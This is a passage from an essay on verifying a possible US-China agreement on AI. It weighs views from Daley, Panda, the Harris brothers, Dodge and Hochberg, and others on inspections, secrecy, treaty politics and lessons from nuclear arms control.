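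#### Mark Daley's warnings

Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them, without capping anything. He thinks even this could run into trouble, because solving one verification problem can make another worse.

He warns that the evidence a monitor needs can also reveal secrets. Records that show whether a training run stayed below a limit may also show how fast a country can mobilise its computers and how a laboratory organises its work. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, since software that finds a hidden training run can also extract more secrets from harmless records, including ones from years ago. He also warns that experts can't decide how much checking is enough. They can estimate the chance of missing a violation, but politicians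 decide what chance to accept, and opponents of an agreement can treat every imaginable way of cheating as a fatal flaw.

These problems can make each other worse. A country that fears spying gives monitors less data, so the other side is less certain of its compliance and its politicians demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley's main remedy, which he calls "filterability", is for monitors to collect proof of compliance in a form they can separate from everything else, and for the inspected country to be able to check what they took and kept.

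Engineers may be able to build this filter. Chemical inspectors already have a simple version, an analyser that recognises banned chemicals without showing what else is in a sample. Cryptographers have methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An article in Lawfare argues that verifying what AI developers do is possible but not trivial. Daley knows of these methods and cites an experiment that reduced leakage in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would work against a hostile government. Even with a perfect filter, politicians would have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept.

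#### Ankit Panda's lessons

Panda, a nuclear weapons analyst, complains that writers on AI confuse the IAEA's checks on civilian industry with arms-control inspections, which check that rivals keep to agreed limits. MIRI's draft needs both, because its inspectors would watch private companies and assure each of two rival governments that the other is complying. Panda advises governments to do the technical groundwork now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and to avoid designing verification around the worst case.

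Daley offers some support for preparing early. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments used its work in the 1996 test ban. He adds that AI is moving too fast for preparation to take that long again.

The advice about worst cases is harder to apply to AI. The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between them, and negotiators could tolerate a small risk of cheating. If MIRI is right, one hidden AI project could kill everyone. If AI progress is more gradual, a hidden project would put a country some months ahead, and the missile treaties are a better guide. Much of the disagreement about how strict inspections must be is about which of these is true.

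#### The Harris brothers and the negotiators

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that has advised the American government on AI risks, interviewed arms-control negotiators and published the results as "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to approve it. He also said the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence does not exist today.

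The brothers expect a deadly accident with AI, which they compare to Chernobyl, to push Trump and Xi into direct talks. They want the United States to have enforcement tools ready by then. In July 2026 Jeremie Harris had sounded more open to a treaty with China, which he said might have to be "on the table", according to NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*.

The Senate is a smaller obstacle than he suggests, because presidents can make agreements without the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs. In 1972 Congress approved the first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers by ordinary majorities, and the 2015 Iran deal was not a treaty either. But the next president abandoned the Iran deal within three years, and MIRI wants an agreement that might have to last for decades. The negotiators' pessimism deserves some weight because they have experience with such talks. But they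 are judging current politics, which the Harris brothers themselves expect a disaster to change.

Others see more room for smaller steps. War on the Rocks describes the new US-China dialogue on AI as a way to build confidence, with no verification, enforcement or limits on either side. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, calls a return to superpower treaties doubtful now that there are three major nuclear powers. It says agreement may be easier where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field. Such measures would reduce some dangers but would not restrict AI research.

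#### Those who reject the nuclear comparison

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026) oppose any AI treaty. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inventory would look the same either way. They disclose that the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, from a conversation with one of them. They also expect that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese government would let its own companies cheat.

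Dodge and Hochberg also argue that sharing a technology under international supervision can spread it. After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, countries received nuclear equipment and training for civilian use, and some of it ended up in weapons programmes. This is a fair warning to anyone offering AI technology as a reward for joining a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, software and expertise, and to move ahead as fast as possible.

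Dodge and Hochberg's own plan relies on tracking chips, which undermines their claim that computing power cannot be inspected. They concede that the present controls miss many chips, but inspectors with a right to enter Chinese data centres should find more smuggled chips than officials working from abroad. They are right that counting chips does not reveal what a finished model is doing, but MIRI's draft mainly limits training, which counting chips does help to constrain.

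The evidence on China's intentions is mixed. Seth Center, who led the American side in the 2024 talks on AI, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that Chinese officials used those talks to seek an advantage. He also says that some Chinese researchers now take AI's risks more seriously and that Chinese leaders speak about them more openly.

*Today's AI Threat*, an earlier article from Stanford's CISAC, objects to the nuclear comparison because the comparison may encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that drove the arms race. That is a good reason not to describe every AI risk as a sudden nuclear attack, but a weaker reason to ignore what nuclear inspectors learned. One can borrow their methods without believing that the dangers are alike, and Daley and Panda both use the nuclear record in this limited way.

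Shaw and colleagues also think that limits on things inspectors can count suit AI badly, but unlike Dodge and Hochberg, they want restraint before companies release a technology and armies adopt it. In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where they work, gathered over 100 experts near the site of the 1975 Asilomar meeting. The organisers later published seven principles, including human control over the use of nuclear weapons and a duty on AI developers to help anticipate risks. Shaw and colleagues say that several leading companies support continuing the process, but that many firms and investors don't yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.

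The leading AI companies are few in number, like the laboratories that paused DNA experiments in 1974. But unlike those laboratories, they don't depend on government grants, and investors reward them for releasing new models quickly.
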